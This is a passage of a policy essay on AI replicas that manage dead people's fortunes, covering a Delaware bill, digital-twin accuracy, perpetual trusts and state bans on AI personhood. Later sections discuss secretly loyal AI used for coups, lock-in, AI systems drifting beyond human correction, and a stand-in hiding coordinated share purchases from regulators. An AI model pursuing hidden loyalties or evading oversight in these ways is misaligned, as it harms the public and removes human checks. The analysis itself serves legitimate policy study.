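*From bones to bytes* (Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues, 2025) finds that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act gives rights to the dead, although member states may pass their own rules on dead people's data. The paper proposes advance directives about data, with trustees to carry them out, and a right to decide whether one's digital twin continues or is erased. Dennett got much the same result by private agreement, but with colleagues who had no commercial reason to keep his replica going.

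### Death under the Delaware draft

Delaware's draft bill would give a stand-in an office of its own, as the manager of an Artificial Intelligence Company. Trust law gives it no such office. Whether the stand-in could keep the office after Helen's death depends on who owns the company. The analysis below is based on the text of 2 June, which legislators have not passed and may change.

In the first case, Helen owns the company herself. Section 81-102 would let her be its member, but sections 8001 and 8005 keep individuals out of the trial, so she could do this only if Delaware later opened the form to everyone. Her death would dissolve the company, because section 81-401 would end her membership and section 81-601 dissolves a company without a member. The company would also dissolve if a court appointed a guardian or conservator for her, or found that she could not perform a member's duties.

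Helen could not solve this by leaving the company to Leo. A transfer takes effect only when someone files an amended certificate with the state, and by then the company would already have dissolved. Her executor could wind it up, selling its assets and paying its debts. The draft gives whatever remains to "the member". The company would no longer have a member, but the remainder would presumably go to Helen's estate.

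Dementia would not necessarily have the same effect. Helen could apparently remain the member while Ruth acted for her under a durable power of attorney, which is neither a guardianship nor a court finding. The stand-in could not act for her in this way, because the draft requires any representative a member appoints to be an individual, which it defines as a living human being.

Now suppose that a Delaware statutory trust owns the company. A statutory trust is a business entity created by filing a certificate. Trustees run it, beneficial owners profit from it, and it ordinarily survives a beneficial owner's death. Section 81-102 lists statutory trusts among the permitted members. It does not list ordinary trusts like the one Ruth runs for Leo, though her trust could own an LLC that qualifies.

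If Helen set up a statutory trust, got it into the trial and made her stand-in the manager of its company, the company would continue after her death, with the trust still its member and the stand-in still its manager. Under the draft, then, a company closes when its human owner dies, but not when its owner is an entity and the human behind that entity dies.

The trustees would still have all of a member's powers over the AI, including the power to replace it. Helen might try to remove that check by requiring the trustees to use their powers as the stand-in advised, which would leave the AI supervising itself. The draft does not expressly forbid such a clause, but it would be hard to reconcile with section 81-405, under which the member owes the company loyalty and care, and the committee that admits applicants could reject Helen's trust. Because each test is limited to 24 months, her stand-in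 also could not stay in office for long unless Delaware made the scheme permanent.

### How well a digital twin predicts its original

All these arrangements assume that the stand-in would choose roughly as Helen would have. Researchers have tested this assumption with "digital twins", language models given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer as that person.

The largest test is by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. Members of a representative American panel had answered 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background, which took nearly two and a half hours on average. The researchers gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, so that it could act as that person's digital twin. They registered 164 outcomes in advance, ran 19 new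 studies on both the humans and the twins, and compared each twin with its human.

They measured accuracy by the distance between the twin's answer and the human's, as a share of the whole scale. The twins scored 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629, and people from the same panel who answered earlier questions twice scored 0.817 against themselves. Suppose that Helen has $10 million and must decide how much of it to invest in shares, anywhere from nothing to all of it. If the averages carried over to that decision, the errors would look like this.

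| Who answers for Helen | Average miss on a 100-point scale | Average miss on $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Helen herself, asked again | 18 points | $1.8 million |
| Her digital twin | 25 points | $2.5 million |
| A random number | 37 points | $3.7 million |

The personal information improved accuracy surprisingly little. Twins given only fourteen basic facts, such as age, income and religion, were about as accurate as twins given the full file. The extra detail did help with ranking people. A twin might correctly rank Helen as more cautious than her neighbour and still get the amount badly wrong. In a study where people rated their lack of control, for example, the extra detail raised the correlation between twins and humans from about 0.1 to 0.56, but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91. Across all the outcomes, the average correlation was about 0.2, which is weak.

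The digital twins' answers also varied less than the humans' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is a serious fault in a stand-in for someone with unusual wishes, and such people have the most reason to want one. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reports that the researchers identified five such distortions in their *Science Advances* study.

Earlier results sounded more impressive. IBM's *Meet your AI twin* describes a Stanford study whose twins matched their humans' answers to a large social survey with 85% accuracy, which it says is about as consistent as the humans were with themselves. Peng and colleagues explain that the 85% is the twins' accuracy divided by the humans' own consistency, so if the humans repeated 80% of their answers, the twins would have matched 68%. The same twins reached a correlation of 80% on personality tests but 66% in economic games,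 which are closer to decisions about money. In another study, on the panel that Peng and colleagues later used, the twins' accuracy was 88% of the humans' consistency, but they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested.

Helen's stand-in might do better than any of these, because GPT-4.1 is well behind current models and a record of every investment she made is better evidence about investing than a personality test. Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education. More material might not help, because a summary one-tenth as long worked about as well as the full file. The best check would be to have the stand-in write down each choice before Helen made hers, for a year or two, and compare them. She can do this only while she is alive and competent.

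Whether the stand-in's errors lean in one direction matters as much as how large they are. If it sometimes spends too much on a boiler and sometimes too little, the mistakes roughly cancel, and Helen can correct the worst of them. But if it always invested a little more cautiously than Helen would, and earned 4% a year instead of 6%, the shortfall would compound, and her $10 million would grow to about $22 million in twenty years instead of $32 million.

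For most investing, though, a careful trustee would serve Leo well enough without imitating his grandmother Helen, and might do better than she did. A likeness of her would be most valuable for decisions that depend on what she would have wanted, such as whether to forgive a cousin's debt or cut off a grandson who had lied to her. Those decisions are rare and personal, so her past choices give the system little to learn from. After her death nobody can tell whether it decided correctly, just as the Arizona judge could not tell whether Christopher Pelkey would have forgiven the man who shot him.

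## How an AI stand-in could entrench power

Entrenchment means making power hard to remove by the means that normally limit it, such as death, taxes, courts or elections. An AI stand-in that controlled a fortune could entrench power in two ways. If it stayed faithful to Helen, her wishes could govern the money for a century after her death. If it drifted away from her wishes, the money could serve the aims of a system that no living person had chosen. A more accurate copy of Helen would be less likely to drift but would strengthen her control over the money, so better technology would not solve both problems.

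Helen's $10 million is too little to trouble anyone outside her family. The arrangement is more worrying for fortunes a thousand times larger, or if many rich people make it.

### Dead-hand control

Dead-hand control is control over property by the wishes of someone who has died. English judges began to limit it in the seventeenth century with the rule against perpetuities, which American states inherited. Under the classic version of the rule, a future gift is valid only if the recipient is certain either to become entitled to it or to lose the chance within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the owner made the gift (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach 2005, *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*).

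Suppose Helen leaves money in trust for Leo during his life and then for any of his children who reach 21. The gift to the children is valid because Leo is alive now and each of his children will either reach 21 or die within 21 years of his death. A gift to whichever of Leo's grandchildren reach 21 would fail, since some might be born long after everyone now living had died. In practice the rule lets people tie up property for about a hundred years. English drafters extend the period by measuring it from the death of the last survivor among a British monarch's now-living descendants.

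Only human lives count for this purpose, and a stand-in that never died would make the limit meaningless. But the rule restricts future gifts and does not stop an owner from keeping property, so a company can own the same building for 300 years. An AI that was a legal person and owned Helen's fortune outright would escape the rule in the same way.

The rule was meant to keep land on the market and to limit the control that dead owners have over property. The first purpose matters less now that most trustees can sell what they hold and reinvest the proceeds. Some lawyers defend the second by pointing out that nobody can foresee what a family or a country will need in a hundred years. Others, including the English Law Commission, have appealed to fairness between generations. A stand-in weakens the argument from foresight, because it could respond to events that Helen never imagined. But it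 strengthens the argument from fairness, because the living would find it much harder to get around a stand-in that keeps adapting her plans than a fixed set of instructions.

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, tested the limits of the old law. He left his family comparatively little and put about £600,000 in trust. According to The New Law Of Property's *The Rule Against Accumulation*, the trustees had to reinvest all the income until his sons, and all their descendants alive at his death, had died. The courts upheld the will because all those people were alive when Thellusson died. This alarmed Parliament, which passed the Accumulations Act in 1800. The Act usually limited such reinvestment to 21 years after a death, but it did not undo Thellusson's trust.

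At 5% a year, £600,000 would have grown to about £10.7 million by 1856, when the last of those descendants died. By most accounts the heirs received little more than the original sum, because lawsuits and poor management had used up the growth.

Benjamin Franklin's bequests did better. In 1789 he added a clause to his will that gave £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend at 5% interest to young married craftsmen. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. He expected each fund to end with about £4 million, or some $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. When the 200 years ended, Boston's fund held between $4 million and $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. They fell short partly because craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship and wanted to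 set up shop had become rare.

Franklin's funds could last so long because the law treats gifts for public purposes more generously than gifts to a family. But costs and changing circumstances limited what either man achieved more than any rule did, and an AI could reduce both problems. It could manage investments cheaply for decades, and a stand-in for Franklin might have noticed in 1850 that apprentices were disappearing and worked out whom he would have wanted to help instead.

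### Trust money and the states that dropped the rule

Many American states have abandoned the rule for trusts, mainly because of a tax law. Since 1986 the federal government has taxed transfers that skip a generation, but it exempts a certain amount per person. If that amount goes into a trust, neither it nor its later growth is subject to estate tax when a child or grandchild dies, for as long as the trust lasts. Congress let the states decide how long a trust could last. The exemption rose from $1 million at first to $12.92 million by 2023, which would cover Helen's whole fortune.

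Sitkoff and Schanzenbach measured how much money moved as a result. They used annual reports of the trust assets held in each state, which banks and similar institutions filed with federal regulators between 1985 and 2003. Using a method called differences-in-differences, they compared the change in a state that dropped the rule with the change over the same years in states that kept it. This removes the effect of lasting differences between states and of anything that affected every state at once, such as a rising stock market. They also controlled for other changes in trust law and for each state's population and income.

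On average, dropping the rule raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion, or 20%, and its average trust account by $200,000. Seventeen states had dropped it by 2003, which implies a total increase of roughly $100 billion, about a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports. The 95% confidence interval for that total runs from $11 billion to $200 billion, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The figures leave out trustees that did not report to federal regulators, and they cannot separate money in new trusts from money in old ones that moved.

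States that taxed the income of trusts from out of state had no observable gain from dropping the rule against perpetual trusts. South Dakota, Idaho and Wisconsin allowed perpetual trusts before 1986, but held no more trust money then than one would expect. So most of these donors seem to have wanted perpetual trusts mainly as a way to avoid tax.

This is some comfort, since it suggests that few rich people cared much about controlling their great-great-grandchildren. But a perpetual trust has given the donor very little control over the distant future, because no document can cover everything that might happen in 300 years. An AI stand-in would make the extra centuries more attractive to someone who wanted that control.

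The study is also a warning about competition between governments. The states that gained most collected no direct tax from the trusts they attracted. Local banks and lawyers, who earned the fees, lobbied for the change. According to Sitkoff's *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection*, nearly half the states had abolished or effectively abolished the rule since 1986. By 2014 a majority allowed perpetual trusts or something close to them, according to an article by Steven Horowitz and Sitkoff excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are perpetual trusts unconstitutional (in five states)?* In Nevada, whose constitution forbids perpetuities, supporters of the trusts lost a 2002 referendum on removing the ban, 60% to 40%. The legislature then allowed trusts to last 365 years anyway.

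South Dakota has been the most successful competitor. Kraning, in *Trust the Process* (2025), reports that trust companies there held $104 billion in 2011 and $607 billion in 2021, and that one of them works with more than 118 billionaires. The state dropped the rule in 1983 with a thirteen-word law, apparently to help a gold-mining company that wanted to operate for more than a century. Kraning attributes most of the later growth to other advantages, including secrecy and no state income tax. In 1997 the state also introduced directed trusts and trust protectors, which Helen would use to make Ruth follow the stand-in's orders. A state with that record would probably be among the first to welcome trusts run by stand-ins, and owners would need only one such state.

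### What a century of compounding does

Suppose a fortune makes up 0.1% of a country's wealth. It earns 5% a year after inflation, all of it reinvested, while the country's total wealth grows at 2%, in line with its economy. The fortune's share grows by a factor of 1.05 ÷ 1.02 each year, or about 18 over 100 years.

Three taxes of 40%, one for each generation, leave 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of the fortune, so its share rises about 4-fold instead of 18-fold. The timing of the taxes doesn't matter as long as the rate of return stays the same. If the owner pays out about 3% each year, the fortune grows only as fast as everything else, so its share stays level.

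| What happens over 100 years | Share at the end, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Earns 5% and reinvests everything | 1.8% |
| Loses 1% a year to costs | 0.7% |
| Pays a 40% tax three times | 0.4% |
| Pays out about 3% a year | 0.1% |
| Pays out 5% a year | 0.014% |

Inheritance also divides a fortune among heirs. If every owner has two children who split the inheritance equally, the fortune has eight owners after three generations. With the three taxes, each has about half the founder's share. A stand-in that kept the fortune together and avoided the taxes would control 37 times as much as any one of the eight.

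The steady return is the least realistic assumption. A fortune that averages a 5% return but swings by about 20 percentage points in a typical year grows at only about 3% over the long run, because it takes a 25% gain to recover from a 20% loss. Its share would then rise less than 3-fold in a century. Some fortunes would also be wiped out by a war, a revolution or one bad investment, and the table shows only fortunes that survive.

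The arithmetic also assumes that other people spend what they earn. If every investor earned 5% and reinvested it all, the country's wealth would grow faster than 2% and the fortune would not gain on the other investors. Even if others did spend their earnings, the fortune could not outgrow everyone else indefinitely, because at these rates it would own the entire country after about 240 years, and it would run out of investments that paid 5% long before that.

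Advanced AI could make the fortune's share grow faster or slower. If it raised economic growth to 5% and left returns unchanged, the share would not rise. But if machines did most of the work, their owners would probably receive more of the economy's income, and the gap between returns and growth might widen. The 18-fold figure is therefore more useful as an illustration of what taxes and heirs normally prevent than as a forecast.

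### Where personhood matters and where it does not

An owner's control usually weakens well before death. People retire, fall ill or lose interest, and their children want different things. A perpetual trust whose trustee must follow a stand-in prevents this loss of control without any change in the status of AI. The Delaware arrangement, in which a statutory trust owns the company that the stand-in manages, would do the same if legislators passed the draft and made the scheme permanent. The founder's power could therefore last without AI personhood, though personhood would remove the need to find a human trustee.

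A fortune can also be kept intact without AI personhood, because a trust can pay every descendant an allowance and never hand over the capital. An AI that owned the fortune would have no children to divide it among, though the founder's family might still challenge the transfer. In many civil-law countries, children are entitled to a fixed share of a parent's estate, and courts often include large gifts the parent made while alive when calculating that share.

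Legal personhood for an AI stand-in would matter most for its effect on people who can refuse an order, such as trustees. Albert Barnes left his art collection to a foundation outside Philadelphia on strict terms, including that the paintings stay where he had hung them. Half a century after his death, the foundation was short of money, and its trustees asked a court for permission to move the collection into the city. A judge agreed in 2004. An AI stand-in for Barnes would presumably have told the trustees to keep the paintings where they were and to sue anyone who objected.

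Under present law, such a stand-in could direct the trustees, but they could still go to court against its advice. If an AI could be the trustee or the owner, no person would be left who could do that. Even without personhood, a stand-in could do the work of most of the accountants, managers and lawyers who serve a large fortune. That would remove an informal check, since employees who dislike what they see can resign or talk to a journalist.

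People can already hide what they own by dividing it among many companies, as some businesses do to limit damages, but doing this on a large scale takes a lot of staff. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company must disclose it, and investors who act together count as one. Suppose an AI stand-in ran twenty companies that each bought 2%. Together they would own 40% and be legally required to disclose it. But regulators usually prove that investors acted together by finding their messages or questioning the people involved. Here a single system would have made the decisions, and there might be no messages to find.

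Secrecy laws make it easier to hide who owns property. The Pandora Papers, a leak of financial records in 2021, included 81 South Dakota trusts, more than twice as many as for any other state. AI personhood would make owners harder to trace. Investigators who trace a chain of companies expect to find a human at the end. If the last owner could lawfully be an AI, a human owner could secretly instruct it, and investigators might think they had found the final owner.

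Lobbying and lawsuits also don't require AI personhood, because American companies can already do both. Brakel quotes Harari's fear of "corporations without humans" that lobby politicians and sue people. Brakel expects AI systems with legal rights to challenge even modest safeguards in court, such as a requirement to label AI-generated content. An ordinary company following a stand-in's instructions could bring the same case, so banning AI personhood would not prevent such lawsuits. Personhood might let the AI claim free speech in its own name, which could make the case easier to win.

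A stand-in's advantage in politics would be patience. It could back the same proposal every session for fifty years, while a human donor may give up after losing a vote. The Nevada vote shows that one loss need not be final. A fund earning 5% could spend 1% of its value every year and still increase its share of the country's wealth 7-fold in a century (second line of the table). For a $10 billion fund, that spending would be $100 million in the first year and more each year after.

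### Lock-in and loyal AI

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider much longer periods in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can, would make it possible to preserve and pursue a set of goals for millions of years or more.

Human institutions change partly because their members die and the new ones want different things. Digital information can be kept unchanged, so an institution run by AI could store many copies of its goals, compare them regularly and repair any that differed. If the goals did not settle some new question, the institution could start up a copy of a stored mind in its original state, ask it, and discard the copy before its views changed.

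Helen's stand-in could use a simple version of this. Each year, her trustee could start a fresh copy of the system as it was on the day she died, show it the news and ask what to do. The copy would never drift, but it couldn't learn anything that took more than a year to understand.

For lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman require both storage and an institution that is safe from outside interference, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and have given it the means to defend itself. A private trust lacks this protection because it relies on courts to enforce its title and a legislature could abolish it. Their argument therefore shows that old age and forgetfulness need not end a dynasty, but not that a dynasty could survive a hostile government.

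*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might use AI to seize a state. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs and were loyal to one leader, that check would disappear. Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where a system appears to serve everyone but has been built to favour one person, and about a few people having sole access to the most capable AI.

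They are mainly concerned with heads of government, military leaders and the people who run AI companies. A controlling stake in an AI developer would be more useful for a coup than $10 billion worth of offices and supermarket shares, which would help very little. Suppose Helen had founded an AI company and left her voting shares to a perpetual trust that had to follow her stand-in's instructions. The stand-in could then choose the directors of the company that trained it. If the company's models also advised ministers and ran military logistics, and were secretly loyal to the stand-in, Helen would have influence over the state after her death.

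That scenario requires much more than a rich family's trust does. It needs a founder with voting control, models that governments depend on, and engineers who either help or do not notice. Researchers have begun to deliberately train models to be loyal to one person, to see whether auditors can detect the loyalty. If auditors can do so reliably, this route to power becomes much harder. Whether the system is a legal person makes almost no difference to this scenario.

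### When the money serves nobody

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the other danger, which does not need an ambitious founder. It argues that humans could lose control of the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without a coup or an AI rebellion. These systems serve people fairly well at present partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and workers have money to spend on what they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

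If AI did nearly all the work, workers would earn much less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Governments would depend less on their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which can ignore their citizens more than other states can. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have less and less say in decisions. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford to live.

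Kulveit and colleagues mention in passing that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". A stand-in could come to do so without anyone intending it. While Helen is alive, she can correct her system. A generation after her death, nobody who knew her is left to say that it has misunderstood her. The trust may still pay Leo's grandchildren an allowance, but they cannot give the system instructions, and the system may spend most of the trust's income on more computers, more investments and a larger legal budget.

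Competition could make such systems typical even if most founders wanted something better. Suppose 1,000 stand-ins start with equal fortunes, and half pay out 3% a year to relatives and charities while the other half reinvest everything. With the returns used earlier, the second half would hold about 95% of the money after a century. Most of the money would then be held where people benefit from it least, without any system having to plan this or disobey anyone.

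Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital is not enough to stay powerful when technology changes fast. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. This is reassuring about the first danger, because a stand-in that copied the investment habits of someone who died in 2026 might be badly out of date by 2050. It is less reassuring about the second, because a stand-in that stuck to Helen's habits might lose ground to AI systems without those habits, rather than to other people as the aristocrats did.

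*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while human influence slowly declines. That is a lot to assume over several decades. People priced out of housing by dead people's trusts would be very angry, and they could still vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect reforms to be difficult because wealth can buy influence over politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry's did for decades. But many governments did eventually restrict tobacco, which is encouraging.

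### How much of this is new

Foundations and companies have outlived their founders for centuries without taking over the world, which is a good reason not to panic about stand-ins. But foundations have been fairly harmless for two reasons. First, American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and the last line of the table shows how that affects a fortune's share when returns are also 5%. Second, foundations drift from their founders' aims. Henry Ford II, whose father and grandfather had paid for the Ford Foundation, resigned from its board in the 1970s and complained that it had lost touch with the capitalism that created its money. Donors often resent this drift, but it gives later generations a say. A perpetual family trust has no such payout requirement, and a stand-in would stop its trustees from drifting.

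Governments can also tax, regulate or dissolve almost any entity they have created. Parliament responded to Thellusson's will within three years. But legislators often leave existing arrangements alone, as Parliament left Thellusson's, so if they act late, the largest fortunes may already be outside the new law. England also later loosened its restrictions, and most English trusts created since April 2010 can reinvest their income for up to 125 years. The more a government depends on such fortunes, the less it will want to disturb them. Delaware already relies heavily on income from companies, and a state that relied as much on stand-ins would be unlikely to tax them heavily.

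An AI stand-in may also be a poor copy of its founder. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were only weakly correlated with the humans they copied, and a provider's updates could change a stand-in further. A founder who learned this might decide not to use one, which would reduce both dangers. But if the founder went ahead anyway, living people still wouldn't control the money. Ruth would have to follow the stand-in's instructions even though they no longer reflected what Helen wanted.

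The best argument for stand-ins is that they could give other people the kind of representation rich people already have. Rich people employ lawyers, accountants and lobbyists, while a tenant with a broken boiler has to argue with the landlord after work. An AI that knew the tenant's circumstances could write every letter, meet every deadline and check the lease against the law at almost no cost. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with a faster economy.

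Equal representation could make courts and public consultations fairer, and perhaps help people resist the lobbying described above. It would not make people equally rich, because a billionaire's stand-in has wealth to reinvest and a tenant's does not. Nearly all the benefit of equal representation comes while the person is alive and can correct or dismiss the stand-in. If the stand-in's authority ended when the person died, a tenant would lose very little, but a founder who wanted to control a fortune for 300 years would lose almost all of that control.

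## Bans on AI personhood, and rules aimed at control of property

Since 2022, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills against AI personhood, and four states have enacted them, according to Alexander and Caviola (2026). The bans stop an AI from owning Helen's fortune, but they have little bearing on Ruth, who owns it as trustee and does what the stand-in tells her. To cover her case, a legislature would need rules about who controls property as well as who owns it.

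### The four laws in force

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) section provides that AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood". AI was a side issue in the law, which Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces to Representative Tammy Nichols. She told senators that the farming industry had raised the subject because it feared personhood for animals. She also described a planned Texas brothel that was supposedly about to give its robots workers' rights. Her first draft denied personhood to all animals and inanimate objects, which could have included humans and companies. Within a week she added the word "nonhuman" and a clause protecting companies and other entities that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022.

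Utah's 2024 law is the most thorough. It bars courts, the legislature, local councils and rule-making agencies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other kind of person, so it rules out a company-like status for AI as well as a human-like one. An animal rights group challenged the law in January 2025, but a judge dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional. Although the law purports to bind the legislature, a later legislature can repeal it like any other statute.

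North Dakota and Tennessee instead changed the definition of "person" in their state codes. North Dakota's original bill would also have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies, but the version passed in 2023, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, excludes only AI, animals, inanimate objects and environmental elements. Tennessee's law, which took its final form in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine". The House passed it by 93 votes to 2, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). An earlier version would also have defined "life" and "human being", according to LegiList's *SB 837* (2026), but the enacted law deals only with "person".

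Alexander and Caviola count all four laws as bans on AI personhood, but these two are weaker than that label suggests. A definition governs how judges read a word in the state's statutes, but does not clearly stop them from recognising some right for an AI where no statute applies. North Dakota's definitions also do not apply where "the context otherwise requires", and similar wording helped Bayern defend the memberless company in New York.

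### Bills on ownership and corporate office

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient". It would void any marriage to an AI and any appointment of one as an officer, director or manager of a company. The law could not recognise an AI as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property. Anyone who created, deployed or operated an AI that could affect people's welfare, property or safety would have to keep "proper oversight" of it.

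Another clause of the bill would attribute assets that an AI generates or manages to "the person responsible" for the AI's development, deployment or operation. Suppose one company develops Helen's stand-in, another runs it on its servers, and Ruth uses it to manage Leo's trust. Any of the three could be the responsible person, but Leo, the beneficiary, could not. A court would probably not take the trust away from him, but the drafters should have stated that existing owners and beneficiaries keep their rights. Ehrett supports the bill's general direction but complains that its definition of AI covers nearly all computing "from calculators on up" and that the bill leaves terms such as "proper oversight" undefined.

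The bill had its third committee hearing on 13 November 2025, where the technology industry group TechNet opposed it. As of July 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 469* (2025) showed no later steps.

Missouri's version did better at first. A House committee approved it 10–0, and nobody spoke against it at the hearing, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. It has similar bans on ownership and corporate office, but lets companies show proper oversight by following a recognised standard for managing AI risk. The legislative tracker ungovr lists the House bills as having died when the session ended. A Senate committee had put the same provisions into another bill, but in September Alexander and Caviola did not count Missouri or Wisconsin among the states with a ban. Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959 would have barred AI systems from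 marrying or holding any legal rights or responsibilities.

In September 2026 Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in Kentucky. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported that the bill would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use AI as a shield from criminal liability. Camuel is a Democrat, whereas Republicans sponsored the measures in Idaho, Utah, Tennessee and Ohio.

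Federal law's general definition of "person" covers individuals and companies and does not mention AI. Congress could expressly exclude AI, but states decide most questions about who may own a house, form a company or serve as a trustee. Ehrett's main suggestion for Congress is to clarify that the federal law protecting internet companies from lawsuits over their users' posts does not protect the makers of generative AI.

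### Dignity, accountability and control

Many sponsors give religious reasons. Claggett has cited the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. Senator Mark Pody, a sponsor of Tennessee's law, wanted to distinguish AI from "God-created life", according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

Ehrett makes a secular argument about dignity. If an AI becomes a person because it performs well on cognitive tests, people may start to regard humans with intellectual disabilities as lesser persons. This is a good reason not to make intelligence the test for personhood. It is a weaker objection to giving AI a company-like status, because people don't see a company's right to own property as a judgment of anyone's intelligence.

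The second reason is accountability. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that AI systems do not "bear responsibility for consequences", as Brakel reports. On 30 October 2026 he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. Zucca's model of a firm split into a hundred small entities partly supports that fear. But legislators can protect accountability directly. A California law described in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously, which helps an injured cyclist whatever the AI's legal status.

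Supporters also want humans to stay in control, which is Claggett's stated aim. Ehrett adds that personhood could hand power to AI companies. An AI cannot exist outside somebody's data centre, so the company that ran it would naturally become its guardian and speak for its interests in politics. The company could then lobby for itself while claiming to defend a helpless client. This seems to me the supporters' best argument, because it does not depend on what AI systems are like or whether they would ever disobey anyone.

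The public seems to agree with the sponsors. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters that Brakel cites, 77% said AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. But the majority's answer supports rules about control at least as much as a ban on personhood, because an AI that is legally a tool can still run a shop, as Luna does.

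### Whether it is too early to ban

Alexander and Caviola do not want personhood for present language models, but they argue that a limited legal status might one day help hold advanced AI agents to the law. They also point out that scientists disagree about AI consciousness and that legislation cannot settle the question. Because laws can be hard to undo, they prefer small trials and narrow bans, such as bans on AI voting, marriage between humans and AI, or AI access to bank accounts. They accept that an AI could use property rights to gain wealth and power in ways that harm everyone else.

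Reversibility is a stronger argument against granting rights than against banning them. Tennessee could undo its ban by deleting a line from its code. If it let AI systems own property and later regretted it, it would have to take that property from owners who could afford lawyers and, on Salib and Goldstein's account, would have a reason to fight. Their theory does give one reason not to wait. They think humans must grant rights early to be trusted, so a ban would make humans seem less trustworthy. How much that matters depends on whether conflict is as likely as their first game implies.

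Alexander and Caviola have a stronger argument about consciousness. Ohio's declaration that AI systems are nonsentient adds nothing to its ban on ownership, and it would be an obstacle if legislators later wanted to forbid cruelty to some AI systems. The four enacted laws avoid this mistake. A Utah senator who supported his state's ban remarked that the legislature could protect the Great Salt Lake without making it a person, and the same is true of an AI.

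After reading the debates in Idaho and Utah and questioning two sponsors of the bans, Kalantry concluded that the sponsors equate being a legal person with being genetically human. That view fits both states' protection of embryos, but it cannot explain why companies are legal persons. Kalantry still agrees that AI should not be a legal person at present, because it has no interests of its own and because victims would do better to sue its developer. Bad reasoning is a poor ground for repealing a law that reaches the right result, but it causes trouble when a judge has to apply the law to something its sponsors never considered, such as a company controlled only by an AI.

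### Three cases

In the first of three hypothetical cases, Helen's will names her stand-in as the owner of her house. In the second, a company appoints Luna as its manager. In the third, Helen is dead and Ruth, as trustee, must follow the stand-in's instructions.

| Type of law | AI named as owner | Company with an AI manager | Trustee who obeys a dead founder's replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "person" (North Dakota, Tennessee) | Stops it under the state's statutes | May keep the AI out of a formal office, but not out of control | No effect |
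| Ban on personhood (Idaho, Utah) | Stops it, and stops judges from allowing it | Much the same | No effect |
| Ban on ownership and office (Ohio and Missouri bills) | Stops it | Voids the appointment, but a human manager can follow the AI | Adds a duty of oversight |
| Kentucky's proposal, as announced | Stops it | Humans cannot blame the AI for crimes | Humans cannot blame the AI for crimes |

The gift in the first case would fail even without these laws. A ban matters more for the future, when a judge might otherwise accept an AI as an owner or trustee. Preventing that is a benefit because a human trustee can refuse an order or go to court, as the trustees of the Barnes collection did.

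In the second case the company is the legal person, and it remains one under the bans. Alexander and Caviola note that the bans do not address companies run by non-persons. Ohio's bill does address them, but only if the AI holds an office. If a human director signed whatever Luna decided, there would be no appointment to void. A founder could also avoid the ban by forming the company in Delaware, if Delaware passes its draft.

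The laws barely reach the third case. Ruth is a human and holds legal title, while the stand-in holds neither title nor office. Ohio's duty of oversight might let Leo sue her if she never checked what the system was doing. But even if she checked every instruction carefully and disagreed with it, the terms of the trust would still require her to obey it.

### A human who can refuse

The simplest rule about control is that a natural person must be in charge. British law already requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. A similar rule for American LLCs would prevent Bayern's memberless company and the pair of companies that own each other.

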